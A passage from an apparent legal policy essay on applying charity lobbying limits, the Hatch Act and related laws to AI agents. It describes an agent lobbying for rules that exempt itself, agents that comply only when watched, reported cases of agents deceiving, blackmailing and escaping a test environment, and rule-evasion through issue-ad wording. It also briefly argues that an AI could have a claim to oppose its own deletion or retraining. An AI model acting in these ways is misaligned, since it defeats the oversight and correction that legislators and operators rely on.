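According to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*, a message to the general public also does not count as lobbying if it lacks a specific call to action. The test measures spending, so unpaid volunteers' time does not count either. A charity could send two hundred volunteers to the state capitol to talk to legislators for a day and have to count little more than the cost of the buses.

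"Legislation" here means bills, resolutions and similar items before Congress, a state legislature or a local council. It also includes ballot measures, which the federal ban on foreign money does not cover. It does not include agency regulations.

### Why Congress may attach these conditions

The IRS refused 501(c)(3) status to Taxation With Representation of Washington, a nonprofit, because lobbying would have been a substantial part of its work, and the group sued. It relied on a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court reasoned that denying people a tax exemption because of what they say amounts to penalising them for saying it. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. As Hudson recounts in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress "has not infringed any First Amendment rights", because it had only declined to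 pay for lobbying.

The group could still lobby with money that donors had not deducted from their taxes. FIRE's *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, a summary by a free-speech organisation, notes that a nonprofit could set up a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4) to lobby with non-deductible donations. In a concurring opinion, three justices said that the limit was constitutional only because this option existed, and the Court later confirmed that they had described its holding accurately.

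The D.C. Circuit's *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000) applied the same reasoning to the campaign ban. Four days before the 1992 presidential election, the Church at Pierce Creek in Binghamton, New York, ran full-page ads in USA Today and the Washington Times that urged Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. At the bottom of each ad, the church invited tax-deductible donations to pay for it. The IRS revoked the church's tax-exempt status, the first time it had done so to a genuine church for involvement in politics.

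The church sued and lost. The court held that having less money to spend on religious activities was not a constitutionally significant burden, and that the ban did not discriminate between viewpoints because it applied to every candidate and party. It also thought the effect on the church was likely to be "more symbolic than substantial", because the church could simply describe itself as tax-exempt again if it stayed out of future campaigns.

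The lobbying limit has firmer legal support than the campaign ban. The Supreme Court upheld the limit against a free-speech challenge in *Regan*, but it has never heard such a challenge to the ban, and *Branch Ministries* was mostly about religion. A legislature that copied the charity rules for AI could therefore rely more confidently on *Regan* for a limit on lobbying than for a total ban on campaigning.

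### The religious broadcasters' settlement

The IRS has rarely enforced the campaign ban against churches. In 2008 an advocacy group began encouraging pastors to preach about candidates, hoping to provoke a court case. More than thirty churches took part in the first year, and the IRS investigated one and soon dropped the matter. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IRS opened 205 investigations into campaign activity by charities of all kinds from fiscal year 2010 to 2017.

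In August 2024 National Religious Broadcasters, another religious nonprofit and two churches sued to have the ban declared unconstitutional. The government at first defended the ban, citing *Regan*, but under the new administration it joined the plaintiffs in July 2025 in asking Judge J. Campbell Barker to approve a settlement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Religious Broadcasters v. Werfel*, the proposed settlement said that a house of worship would not be intervening in a campaign if it spoke to its congregation in good faith, through its customary channels and in connection with religious services, about "electoral politics viewed through the lens of religious faith".

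The settlement would have protected only the two churches that sued, but both supporters and opponents expected it to have a wider effect. Americans United for Separation of Church and State, an advocacy group that is itself a charity, objected that churches would be able to share their political views while secular charities still could not endorse anyone.

Barker dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. Federal law generally prevents courts from blocking a tax in advance, and he held that the parties could not avoid this rule by agreement. A church could challenge the IRS's decision if the agency revoked its exemption. According to Word&Way's *Judge Rejects Johnson Amendment Settlement, Keeping Ban on Pastors Endorsing Candidates*, he added that none of the alleged harms could occur if the plaintiffs gave up their tax-exempt status.

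The plaintiffs appealed, and in September 2026 the Justice Department asked the appeals court to reverse the dismissal (da Silva 2026, *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case*, on the broadcasters' website). The appeal concerns only whether Barker should have dismissed the case. Churches may get what they want sooner from the IRS, which has announced it will write guidance much like the settlement.

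A later administration could reinterpret an AI version of the campaign ban in the same way, reading "intervene" more narrowly without a vote in Congress. If it also borrowed the idea that speech to one's own congregation does not count as intervening, an AI company could argue that its assistant talks only to the company's own subscribers, through its customary channel.

### Applying the charity rules to an AI agent

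Suppose the software company from the earlier example receives a public benefit on condition that its AI agent stays within the limits on charities. The results, like those for a copy of the foreign-national ban, are inferences from the wording of the rules.

The donation to a candidate (act 1) and the ad urging people to vote for her (act 2) would both break the condition, however little they cost. Some members of the current Congress have reintroduced the Free Speech Fairness Act, which would allow campaign activity that is part of a charity's ordinary work and costs a trivial amount. A legislature should not copy that exception for AI, because nearly everything an AI agent writes costs a trivial amount.

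The company could run the ad attacking the bill (act 3). Its cost would count against the smaller grassroots allowance if the ad included a request that viewers call their legislators, and otherwise would normally not count at all. If the ad also attacked a legislator who was up for re-election, it might count as intervening in a campaign, even if it never mentioned voting.

The letter asking a legislator to vote "no" (act 4) would not count against the allowance if the legislature had copied the self-defence exception and replaced "organization" with "AI agent". The bill would restrict AI agents, and the exception would let an agent write to the legislature about its own existence, powers and duties as often as it liked. The amendment that exempts agents like itself (act 5) would not count either, for the same reason. The charity rules would then limit what the agent could say about farm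 subsidies but not about the regulation of AI.

This is the opposite of what a legislature worried about self-dealing would want, and the obvious remedy is to leave the exception out. But without the exception, a legislature could abolish an organisation and also limit how much the organisation may say about it, which seems unfair. If an AI system ever had interests that mattered morally, it would be unfair in the same way to limit what it could say about a bill to delete it or change what it wants, and self-defence would be the lobbying it had the strongest claim to do. A legislature could compromise by letting AI systems testify about their own treatment when a committee invites them, while counting everything they send uninvited as lobbying.

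The exception for technical advice already works somewhat like this, since it requires a written request from the legislature or one of its committees. A prompt from a congressional aide who uses a chatbot to draft amendments might not qualify, because it is in writing but probably doesn't count as coming from a committee. If prompts did count as requests, most AI drafting for committees would be exempt. Otherwise, a developer might use up its allowance because legislative staff kept asking its chatbot for help.

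Advising a political committee on where to spend its money (act 6) would probably count as participating in a campaign, even if the advice were free. If the committee worked only on a ballot measure, the advice would be lobbying instead, which the agent could do within the allowance.

The template would also not cover lobbying of regulators, because agency regulations are not "legislation" under section 4911. An AI agent like the one in Kolt's cryptocurrency example could therefore press for lenient regulations without using any of its allowance. Preventing this would require a broader definition of "legislation".

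### What $250,000 buys

A dollar limit works when lobbying takes people's time. Suppose an employee who costs $40 an hour needs half an hour to write a personal letter about a bill. Each letter costs $20, so the charity with a $250,000 allowance can send 12,500 of them to legislators. If the letters instead ask members of the public to lobby, the $62,500 grassroots limit pays for 3,125.

Now suppose an AI model writes the letters at a price of $10 per million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word. The price is a round number chosen for illustration, and real prices vary a lot between models.) A 300-word letter takes about 400 tokens:

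400 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.004

At four-tenths of a cent per letter, $62,500 pays for more than 15 million letters to the public, and $250,000 pays for 62.5 million letters to legislators. If all the letters to legislators went to Congress, each of its 535 members would receive more than 100,000. The agent would also have to read some background on each recipient and send the letter, but even if this made each letter cost ten times as much, the charity could write to more than 1.5 million members of the public within its grassroots limit.

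A cap in dollars would still restrict messages that cost money to deliver no matter who writes them, such as television ads and printed letters. It would lose most of its effect on email, online comments and conversation, where writing used to be the main cost.

The cap would still not constrain a charity that bought expensive computers, because section 4911 spreads the price of equipment evenly over its useful life. A $100,000 server that lasted five years would count for only $20,000 a year toward the cap, and less if the charity also used it for other work.

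The older "substantial part" test is no better suited to AI. It counts volunteers' time as well as money, and an AI agent is rather like a volunteer. But the agent can write a letter in seconds, so an hour of its work would look no more substantial than an hour of a human volunteer's, even though the agent could write far more letters.

A legislature could instead cap the number of messages, perhaps at 12,500 a year, the number the charity's $250,000 bought when people wrote the letters. The charity would save the money, and its legislators would receive no more mail than before. This would preserve the benefit Nay saw in cheap lobbying for groups that cannot afford human lobbyists.

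However, a count of messages would count a two-line email the same as a forty-page amendment, and an online post read by a million people as one message. The legislature could instead count contacts, meaning the number of different people the agent reaches. This would account for the post's audience, but would let the agent write to the same senator every hour. It would probably be best to count people for grassroots lobbying and to limit the number of messages to each office for direct lobbying. These caps would still do little to restrict the amendment, because the agent has to send it only once.

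Any cap would also have to account for copies. If every agent had its own allowance, the company could run a thousand agents to get a thousand allowances. Charities could try something similar by splitting up, so section 4911 treats affiliated charities as one. Two charities are affiliated if one must follow the other's decisions on legislative issues, or if one has enough votes on the other's board to control those decisions. Under a similar rule, the company's thousand agents would share a single allowance. Two unrelated companies that used the same model would each have their own allowance because neither controls the other, even if the model's leanings affected both companies' letters.

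A cap on messages is also harder to defend as a refusal to subsidise. If the charity spends $50 on 12,500 emails, hardly any public money is involved, and the government's objection is to the number of emails. But *Branch Ministries* upheld a campaign ban that applies even to speech that costs nothing, so a court might accept a cap on messages as a condition of a tax exemption. The benefit the government offered in return would then matter a great deal.

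### What benefit could carry the condition?

Charities accept limits on their politics because the tax exemption is valuable. An AI agent pays no income tax, so any tax benefit would have to go to the company that builds or runs it. Denying that company a tax deduction would achieve little, because businesses generally cannot deduct lobbying costs already. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule in 1959. A deduction for a letter that costs four-tenths of a cent would also be worth almost nothing.

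Free or cheap time on government computers is the closest equivalent to a charity's exemption. The government could forbid anyone to use these machines for lobbying or campaigning, and a developer that wanted to do either could pay for its own. This closely follows *Regan*. But a condition on what a model does after training would reach much further. A university might train a model on government computers for a month and release it, and thousands of people might then use it to write to their legislators. It would be hard to argue that a month of computing time had subsidised all those letters.

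A licence would cover more developers. A state could require companies to hold one before offering AI agents, and make limits on political activity one of the terms. The churches in the broadcasters' case could give up their exemption and go on preaching, but a developer that refused a required licence would have to stop offering agents. The condition would therefore work as a direct ban. Because a licence is a permission rather than a subsidy, the state could not defend the condition by saying that it had merely declined to pay for someone's politics.

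A government contract falls in between, because the government can specify what it buys. An agency could require that the AI agents it pays for do no lobbying while they do its work. A requirement that the contractor keep all its agents out of politics, including those it sells to private customers, would be more ambitious. Federal law already restricts election spending by contractors themselves.

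If the limits were conditions on receiving computing time and contracts, a developer could decline the offer, and its agents could then do anything the general law allows. The developers most likely to decline are those that can afford their own computers and those that care most about politics, and these are probably the ones a legislature would most want to limit. A university laboratory with a small budget would accept and give up lobbying, which it may never have planned to do.

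The government could make the benefit so valuable that hardly anyone would refuse it, but the more a developer depended on it, the harder it would be to claim that the government was only declining to pay for the developer's politics. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Church at Pierce Creek's loss partly because it was so small, and both the church and the group in *Regan* had another way to speak. Even a very generous offer would not reach someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home, because that person has not asked the government for anything.

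## What does the Hatch Act forbid, and would it fit AI?

A government can limit its workers' political activity because it employs them, without offering a tax benefit in return. The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts nearly all civilian employees of the federal executive branch. Federal agencies now give AI agents some of these employees' work, so the Act fits current AI use more closely than the foreign-national or charity rules do. But the Act depends on distinguishing working hours from free time, which AI agents don't have.

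### What federal employees may and may not do

The Act takes up six short sections of federal law, 5 U.S.C. 7321 to 7326. In the opening section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, Congress declares that it wants employees to take part in politics freely wherever the law does not expressly forbid it. The Act then forbids four things at all hours. An employee may not:

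- use official authority or influence to affect the result of an election;
- knowingly ask for, accept or receive political contributions, apart from a narrow exception for union political funds;
- run for a partisan office, meaning one that candidates seek as representatives of a party;
- knowingly encourage or discourage political activity by people who have business before the employee's office, such as a pending grant application or an ongoing audit.

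Employees also may not engage in "political activity" while on duty, in a government building, in uniform or in a government vehicle. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the independent agency that enforces the Act, defines this as activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan candidate or a partisan group. *A System Under Artificially Intelligent Strain* (Comfort, 2025) explains that being on duty depends on pay status, not location. A Treasury accountant who works from home may not post "Vote for Jones" from her own phone during her paid hours, but she may do so after work.

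Employees keep the right to vote and to express opinions about political subjects and candidates. In their free time, most may also donate money, knock on doors for a candidate, manage a campaign or hold office in a party. The Act allows issue advocacy even at work, if it isn't tied to a party or candidate. The accountant could tell a colleague over lunch that Congress should restrict AI agents, although her agency may have its own rules about such talk.

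Stricter rules cover most staff of the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service, the FEC, OSC and several other bodies, and of two divisions of the Justice Department. These employees may not take an active part in campaigns or party management, even off duty. An FBI agent may vote and say whom she supports, but may not hand out leaflets for a party on a Saturday off.

The Act also covers some state and local employees who work on federally funded programmes. Since 2012 they have been free to run for partisan office unless the federal government pays their entire salary, but they still may not use their positions to sway an election. In December 2025 OSC announced complaints against the sheriff and undersheriff of Chesapeake, Virginia, alleging that they had pressed their staff for campaign contributions.

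Under the U.S. Code, an employee who breaks the rules can be reprimanded, suspended, demoted, dismissed, banned from federal employment for up to five years, or given a civil penalty of up to $1,000, and these penalties can be combined. Breaking the rules is not a crime. If OSC files a complaint, the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employment cases, decides the penalty. Most cases settle before that.

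### From a near-total ban to a workplace rule

Congress titled the Hatch Act of 1939 "An Act to Prevent Pernicious Political Activities". It followed decades of efforts to separate federal jobs from party politics, including the Pendleton Act of 1883, which made it harder for parties to hand out jobs as rewards. The Hatch Act barred nearly all federal employees from active campaigning, even in their free time.

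A union and a group of workers challenged this ban in *United Public Workers v. Mitchell* (1947). Most of the workers had only planned to campaign, so the Supreme Court declined to decide their claims. It did rule on the claim of George Poole, a roller at the Mint in Philadelphia, who had served as a party's ward committeeman and worked at the polls. The Court held, four to three, that Congress could reasonably see active partisanship among employees as a threat to good administration. Justice William O. Douglas objected that Poole was an industrial worker, far removed from policy decisions.

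The Court upheld the ban again in *Civil Service Commission v. Letter Carriers* (1973), by six votes to three. It weighed the employees' interest in speaking as citizens against the government's interest as their employer, and sided with the government. The Court reasoned that officials should carry out the law without favouring a party, and that the public should be able to see that they do. It also reasoned that the party in power should not be able to turn the federal workforce into a political machine, and that employees should not have to do political work to keep their jobs.

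Congress chose a milder rule in 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Hatch Act" and Other Restrictions in Federal Law on Political Activities*, the amendments removed most limits on employees' political activity in their own time and made the ban on politics at work more explicit. The stricter tier keeps roughly the rule that once applied to almost all federal employees.

A legislature that copied the Act for AI would have to choose between these two versions. The 1993 version protects free time, which an AI agent does not have, so the older, harsher version would be easier to apply. Douglas's objection would then apply to some AI systems. A program that sorts an agency's mail has about as much influence over policy as Poole had, while an agent that recommends which taxpayers to audit has a good deal more.

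### How OSC enforces the Act

Complaints have risen quickly. OSC received 694 in fiscal year 2025, about half as many again as in the year before, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*:

| Fiscal year | New complaints | Complaints closed | Warning letters | Disciplinary actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 440 | 280 | 34 | 8 |
| 2021 | 289 | 375 | 62 | 7 |
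| 2022 | 224 | 313 | 73 | 8 |
| 2023 | 263 | 277 | 41 | 3 |
| 2024 | 458 | 391 | 81 | 7 |
| 2025 | 694 | 710 | 94 | 13 |

An earlier release, the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Delivers Exceptional Performance in Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), put the number of disciplinary actions at 17. On either count, OSC disciplined very few of the people it received complaints about, though the figures do not show how many of the other complaints had merit. OSC also gave 777 advisory opinions that year, which means much of its work is telling people what they may do.

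Penalties for ordinary employees vary widely. An employee at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) who ran for governor lost her job and may not return to federal employment for two years. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes a man who accepted a 30-day unpaid suspension after sending coworkers up to ten political messages a day on at least 31 working days. A supervisor who had won a partisan office resigned from it when he learned that his candidacy was illegal, and he received a ten-day suspension.

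In April 2025, OSC went back to its older practice of referring violations by commissioned White House officers to the president instead of the Board (Office of Special Counsel, *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The same guidance let employees display a candidate's mug at work once the election is over, and it paused new cases against people who had left government. OSC lifted that pause in December, after an administrative law judge ruled that the Board could hear such cases (Office of Special Counsel, *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Regarding Jurisdiction Over Former Employees*, 2025).

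Referring a political appointee to the White House usually has few if any consequences, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. OSC found that Martin O'Malley, who ran the Social Security Administration under President Biden, had broken the law by criticising Donald Trump in an interview before the 2024 election. O'Malley had mentioned policy proposals, but OSC concluded that he was telling voters to vote against Trump. He had already left office, so OSC could not seek discipline.

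By August 2026 OSC had open investigations into six senior Trump officials, and five of the investigations were more than ten months old, according to a watchdog group's letter in Government Executive's *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026). OSC closed another complaint, about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's appearance at a campaign rally, within a day or so of receiving it. The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, had filed that complaint and requested the file. Its *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint* (2026) reports that the request turned up no record of how OSC had reached its decision. This is one side's account, and the file the group received may have been incomplete.

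This pattern matters for AI because political appointees may well decide what an agency's chatbot tells the public. If an appointee ordered the chatbot to praise a party, a law modeled on the Hatch Act would rely on the president to punish that appointee.

### Lobbying with public money

The Hatch Act does not cover lobbying. An agency that campaigns for a bill without mentioning a party or candidate may violate a different law, 18 U.S.C. 1913.

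That law, *Lobbying with appropriated moneys* (U.S. Code, 2025), forbids using money appropriated by Congress to pay for any advertisement, letter, personal service "or other device" meant to influence legislation or policy, unless Congress has expressly authorised it. It covers attempts to influence members of Congress and officials "of any government", which would include state legislators, and it applies even before anyone has introduced a bill.

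The law has a large exception that lets federal employees answer a legislator's request and ask, through the proper official channels, for any legislation they think necessary to do the public's business efficiently. An agency can therefore send Congress a draft bill and argue for it. FindLaw's *Lobbying with appropriated moneys* also lists exceptions for communications that the Constitution protects or that foreign policy or national security requires.

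The Justice Department has long read the law narrowly. In a 1989 opinion, it concluded that officials may lobby Congress directly and argue for bills in public speeches, and that the law mainly prevents large grassroots campaigns, which it defined as those costing roughly $50,000 or more. Congress adds further limits in annual spending laws. The 2020 version, posted by PEER (2020), a group that supports environmental employees, barred agencies from spending money on pamphlets, broadcasts or films designed to support or defeat a pending bill, except in presentations to Congress.

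### An agent that works for the government

The Hatch Act defines an employee as "any individual" who works for a covered agency. The word "individual" probably excludes AI agents here, as in the exemption for campaign volunteers, so the Act currently binds the people who use AI at work but not the AI.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) brought such a case in August 2026, when it charged a VA employee with using government resources, including a government licence for Microsoft's assistant Copilot, to make flyers and do other political work for the employee's own campaign and four others. *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026) treats Copilot much like the employee's official email account. The alleged violation lay in what the employee used Copilot for. The VA's inspector general uses a version of the same product to review interview transcripts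 and other inspection data, according to Graham's *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (2026).

This approach becomes less adequate as AI systems do more of the work themselves. In November 2025 the IRS began using AI agents to search and summarise cases in three of its offices, including the one that hears taxpayers' appeals. The vendor told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) that the agents are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money. In August 2026 the VA launched a helpdesk chatbot. *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year* (Will, 2026) describes it as part of a wider effort to connect veterans with their benefits. If such a chatbot recommended a candidate without being told to, OSC might find no employee to charge.

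The analogy with a civil servant is strong here. On Election Day in 2024, a VA technician spent a nearly three-hour mental health test telling a patient which presidential candidate he supported, and said he hoped she would change her mind by the end. She wondered whether his remarks were part of the test and had to retake it to make sure the diagnosis was accurate. He accepted a 21-day suspension. A veteran who asks a chatbot about disability payments similarly needs the service, cannot get it elsewhere and may not know which remarks belong to it. A chatbot that promoted a candidate could reach every veteran who used it that day, rather than one patient at a time.

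An agent could also favour a party without mentioning politics. OSC has charged a former employee of the Federal Emergency Management Agency with telling subordinates, after a disaster in October 2024, to avoid homes that displayed Trump signs. An agent that scheduled the visits could produce the same result without saying anything. It might even do so by accident, for instance if it delayed visits to neighbourhoods where earlier ones had taken longest, and those neighbourhoods mostly voted for one party.

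The ban on misusing official authority would not cover such an accident, because it applies only to acts done "for the purpose of" affecting an election. A version for AI should cover results as well as purpose. Results would be easier to test with an AI agent than with people, since an agency could give the agent a thousand pairs of case files that differ only in the sign on the lawn and compare its decisions. This would also catch ordinary mistakes. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026), a member of Congress says that, according to some VA employees, the department's claims-processing technology produces incorrect information.

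The other argument that carries over well from *Letter Carriers* is about appearances. People are more willing to accept an unwelcome decision about their taxes or benefits if they believe politics had nothing to do with it. An AI agent that endorsed candidates while doing its job would damage that belief even if it treated everyone fairly, as would a fair-minded tax inspector who did the same.

### Which acts would it stop?

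Now suppose the VA hires the software company's agent and gives it $50,000 to publicise veterans' benefits. An election is near, and Congress is considering a bill to restrict AI agents in government. Suppose also that Congress has extended the Hatch Act to AI agents that do government work. The conclusions below are again inferences from the rules' wording.

The donation (act 1), the ad for a candidate (act 2) and the advice to a political committee (act 6) would all be illegal as political activity on duty. A human employee could do any of them off duty with her own money, but the agent has no off-duty time and no money of its own. Existing limits on public spending would forbid the donation and the ad in any case.

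The Hatch Act would not cover the ad against the bill (act 3), the letter to a legislator (act 4) or the amendment (act 5) unless they promoted or attacked a party or candidate. That would leave them to Section 1913, whose wording seems to cover the ad because public money would pay for an attempt to influence legislation. Under the Justice Department's narrower reading, the ad would be a problem mainly if it asked viewers to contact Congress and the campaign cost around $50,000.

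A dollar threshold has the same weakness here as it does for charities. At the price in the earlier example, an agent could write 12.5 million letters urging people to call their legislators before spending $50,000. It could also make the case in conversation (act 8) with veterans who came to it about something else, at almost no extra cost.

The letter and the amendment would be harder to stop. The exception for official channels covers "officers or employees", so an agent that sent them on its own could not easily claim it. But an official could read the amendment, agree that it would help the agency work efficiently and send it to Congress through the usual office. Section 1913 would not forbid this, even if the agent had come up with the idea and written every word.

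Kolt's worry about AI agents writing their own law concerns conflicts of interest, which a different federal law covers. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, an employee generally may not work on a matter that affects her own finances. An AI agent has no finances, but an agency could adopt a similar rule barring AI agents from drafting or enforcing rules about AI agents. This would do more to address the amendment than the Hatch Act and section 1913 combined. It would also be inconvenient, because an agency might particularly want AI help with such technical subjects.

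### When is an AI on duty?

The software company probably sells its agent to other customers. While one copy answers a veteran's question, another may be writing a fundraising email for a Senate candidate. A civil servant would break the law by writing that email on duty, but she might be allowed to write it after work, as long as she did not ask for the money herself. An AI agent has no off-duty hours, so a rule for AI needs some other way to separate government work from political work.

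Congress could treat a model as always on duty, much as the Hatch Act's stricter tier treats an FBI agent. If even one agency bought access to the model, nobody could use it for a partisan campaign. A retired teacher who wanted help with postcards for a school-board candidate in a partisan race would have to find a model that no agency used. Developers would probably sell agencies a separate model or not sell to them.

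A more practical test would be who pays. Copilot would count as on duty when it ran on the VA's licence and off duty when the same employee used a personal account at home. The Hatch Act already applies a similar test to certain White House staff and Senate-confirmed officials whose duties continue around the clock. They may engage in political activity at times and places forbidden to other federal employees, as long as the Treasury doesn't pay for it.

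This rule would protect public money, but a model used by both an agency and a campaign can still carry information from one to the other. If an agent remembered what it had learned from veterans, the campaign could gain a list of people worried about their benefits. The agency could prevent this by requiring separate memory and data. It would be harder to prevent the model from having the same political leanings in both uses, because those leanings come from its training.

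People also bring their opinions to work, and the Hatch Act allows this. But the government's roughly two million civilian employees hold differing opinions, while agents that run on one model would share its leanings, which is the problem Kolt raised. A rule about duty hours does not address this problem. Federal purchasing terms on political neutrality come closer because they apply to the model itself.

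### An assistant that works for everyone

Most people who use AI use a general assistant from a private company. If Congress tried to make every such assistant behave like a civil servant, the reasons for the Hatch Act would apply much less well. The government does not employ the assistant, the assistant does not decide anyone's benefits, and a user who dislikes its politics can switch to another. Section 1913 would not apply, because no appropriated money is involved. The original software company, working for itself, could still send the letter and the amendment and run the ad against the bill.

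Copying the on-duty rule in full would also stop assistants from doing much harmless work. If a general assistant counted as always on duty, it could not help a volunteer translate a leaflet or a candidate shorten her speech. Those are citizens' own political activities, and the Hatch Act was never meant to restrict people who do not work for the government.

One part of the Act could be adapted for private AI assistants. Federal employees may not try to influence the political activity of people whose applications or audits are before their office. A similar rule could bar an assistant from raising candidates, parties or political donations with someone who has come for help with something else. A man who asked it to explain a medical bill would not receive an appeal for a Senate candidate, but he could still bring up politics himself, even to ask for help writing such an appeal.

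It would also have a gap, because the software company's agent could try to persuade customers who raise the subject themselves by asking about the bill (act 8). A legislature could require the agent to disclose its owner's interest in the bill or to give the arguments on both sides, but either requirement would go well beyond the Hatch Act.

### Penalties for something without a career

Suspension and dismissal deter people because they need their salaries and care about their careers. An AI agent has no salary, and whoever runs it would pay the $1,000 penalty. If the VA dismissed the agent, another agency might be using the same model the same day. A five-year ban on the company that supplied the agent would be a much harsher penalty, but the Hatch Act has no penalty for suppliers.

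Dismissal is also meant to stop the person from breaking the rules again. This works for an AI agent too, as long as the agency removes every copy. Correction might work better on agents than on people. OSC sent about seven warning letters for every disciplinary action it obtained in fiscal year 2025, and people sometimes ignore these warnings. One postal worker received a warning after an investigation in 2022 and then ran for the state legislature. An agency can change an agent's instructions across all its copies at once, though it would need to test whether the agent follows them.

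First, someone has to find out what the agent did. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that recent National Archives guidance lets agencies use some AI for "personal convenience" without keeping the usual records. That may be sensible when an employee wants help rewording an email, but if an agent talks to the public or handles cases, a ban on politics would be hard to enforce without a record of its conversations and decisions.

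Comfort argues that AI monitoring of federal employees would put extreme stress on the enforcement system by producing far more reports of violations, some of them false. Automatic checks on millions of chatbot conversations could similarly strain OSC, which had about 123 full-time staff for all its work in fiscal year 2025. Agencies would have to handle most alerts themselves and send OSC only the serious ones.

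The Act is tolerable for people partly because it leaves them many political freedoms. A federal employee can vote, campaign at weekends and resign to run for Congress. An AI agent that was always on duty could do none of these things, so the earlier objection to excluding a system whose interests matter morally applies here too. Congress could make this exclusion less severe by also copying the provision that protects employees' right to express opinions. An agent could then answer honestly if asked for its view of a law about AI, but it still couldn't campaign for the law's opponents.

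## Whom would a ban bind: the AI, its user or its maker?

The foreign-national ban, the charity rules and the Hatch Act all work by threatening a person or organisation with a penalty, such as a fine, a tax bill or the loss of a job. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no money or job of its own to lose. A legislature that wrote "No AI agent may make a contribution" would still have to decide who is held responsible when one does. In the running example, that could be the agent itself, the software company that gave it $50,000, or the developer that trained the model it runs on.

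### The AI as a legal actor

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose placing legal duties on the AI agent itself. The law now directs its commands at people. It controls a corporation through the people who act for it, and if a dog bites a child, the owner may have broken the law but the dog has not. Similarly, an AI agent breaks no law when it does something that would be illegal for a human assistant. A company could therefore escape some legal duties by giving the assistant's job to software, a result the paper calls "manifestly unjust".

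O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category, the *legal actor*. An entity is a legal actor if the law treats its actions as its own and places duties on it. It needs no rights, so it can be a legal actor without being a legal person. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties. Some critics object that an AI system is only a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that we rightly blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could perceive an impending murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

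The proposal relies more on design than on punishment. Developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. If a legislature banned AI contributions, the software company's agent would decline to donate even if the chief executive told it to. This would help while the FEC cannot meet, because nobody would have to detect an illegal donation afterwards.

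Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the legal half of this is workable because similar entities already exist. In Spain, a creditor can sue an investment fund or a community of flat owners in its own name, though neither is a legal person. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. They hold their own assets and need a regulator's approval before they operate. An AI agent could have the same status and pay fines from a computing budget or revenue set aside for it.

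This model is flawed for political spending because the people behind such a fund are not automatically liable for what it does. If the same were true of AI agents, an agent that had spent its whole $50,000 on illegal election ads could not pay the fine, and the company would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this by also holding developers and users responsible. But then fining the agent adds little, and the duty is useful mainly as a design standard.

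Hernandez Delgado doubts that developers can meet that standard. An agent might obey the law during tests but behave differently once oversight weakens, which the paper calls "performative compliance". In Anthropic experiments that the paper cites, agents deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit prohibitions. In a later incident outside the laboratory, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

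An agent could also obey the letter of an election rule but defeat its purpose. If the law banned only express advocacy, the agent could replace "Vote out Senator Smith" with "Tell Senator Smith to stop closing rural clinics" and show the ad to the same voters. Human consultants have done this for decades. To follow the spirit of the rule, an agent would have to work out what worried the legislature and act accordingly. Hernandez Delgado argues that getting an agent to do this is much the same problem as giving an AI system good values, the problem that law-following was meant to avoid.

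Imposing duties without rights also has an ugly precedent in slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this precedent, reject it as a model, and leave open whether AI agents should have rights. A ban on lobbying would make duties without rights harsher, because an agent would have to obey laws it could not ask anyone to change.

### Proving what an agent knew

Many of the rules in the three templates depend on a person's state of mind. A candidate breaks the foreign-money rule only by knowingly accepting the money, and a federal employee misuses authority only by acting with the intention of affecting an election. Whether an AI system can know or intend anything is controversial.

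O'Keefe and colleagues think courts would not have to settle that question, since juries already infer people's intentions from their actions. A court could presume that an agent knows whatever is in its prompt, and perhaps whatever appeared often in its training data. Its instructions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, would be evidence of its purpose. If the software company's agent wrote "A win for Jones would kill the bill" and then donated to Jones, its purpose would be fairly clear.

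Under this approach, a willful violation might be easier to prove against an AI agent than against a person. Kavanaugh noted that many foreigners have probably never heard of the ban on their spending, but a model's training data very likely includes the statute. An innocent-looking chain of thought would be weaker evidence, because it sometimes omits the reasons that determined what the model did.

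A legislature could also leave state of mind out of the offence. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI agents might have their own criminal code, with offences that depend only on the act or on objective signs of intent. For contributions, the offence could require only that an AI agent chose the recipient. This seems the better course, since the aim of a political ban is to keep AI agents out of certain decisions, which does not require establishing whether they are to blame.

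### Telling one agent from its copies

Suppose the software company runs a thousand copies of its agent and each gives $50 to the same candidate. A contribution limit would allow these donations if each copy is a separate legal actor, but would probably forbid them if all the copies are one actor, because that single donor would have given $50,000.

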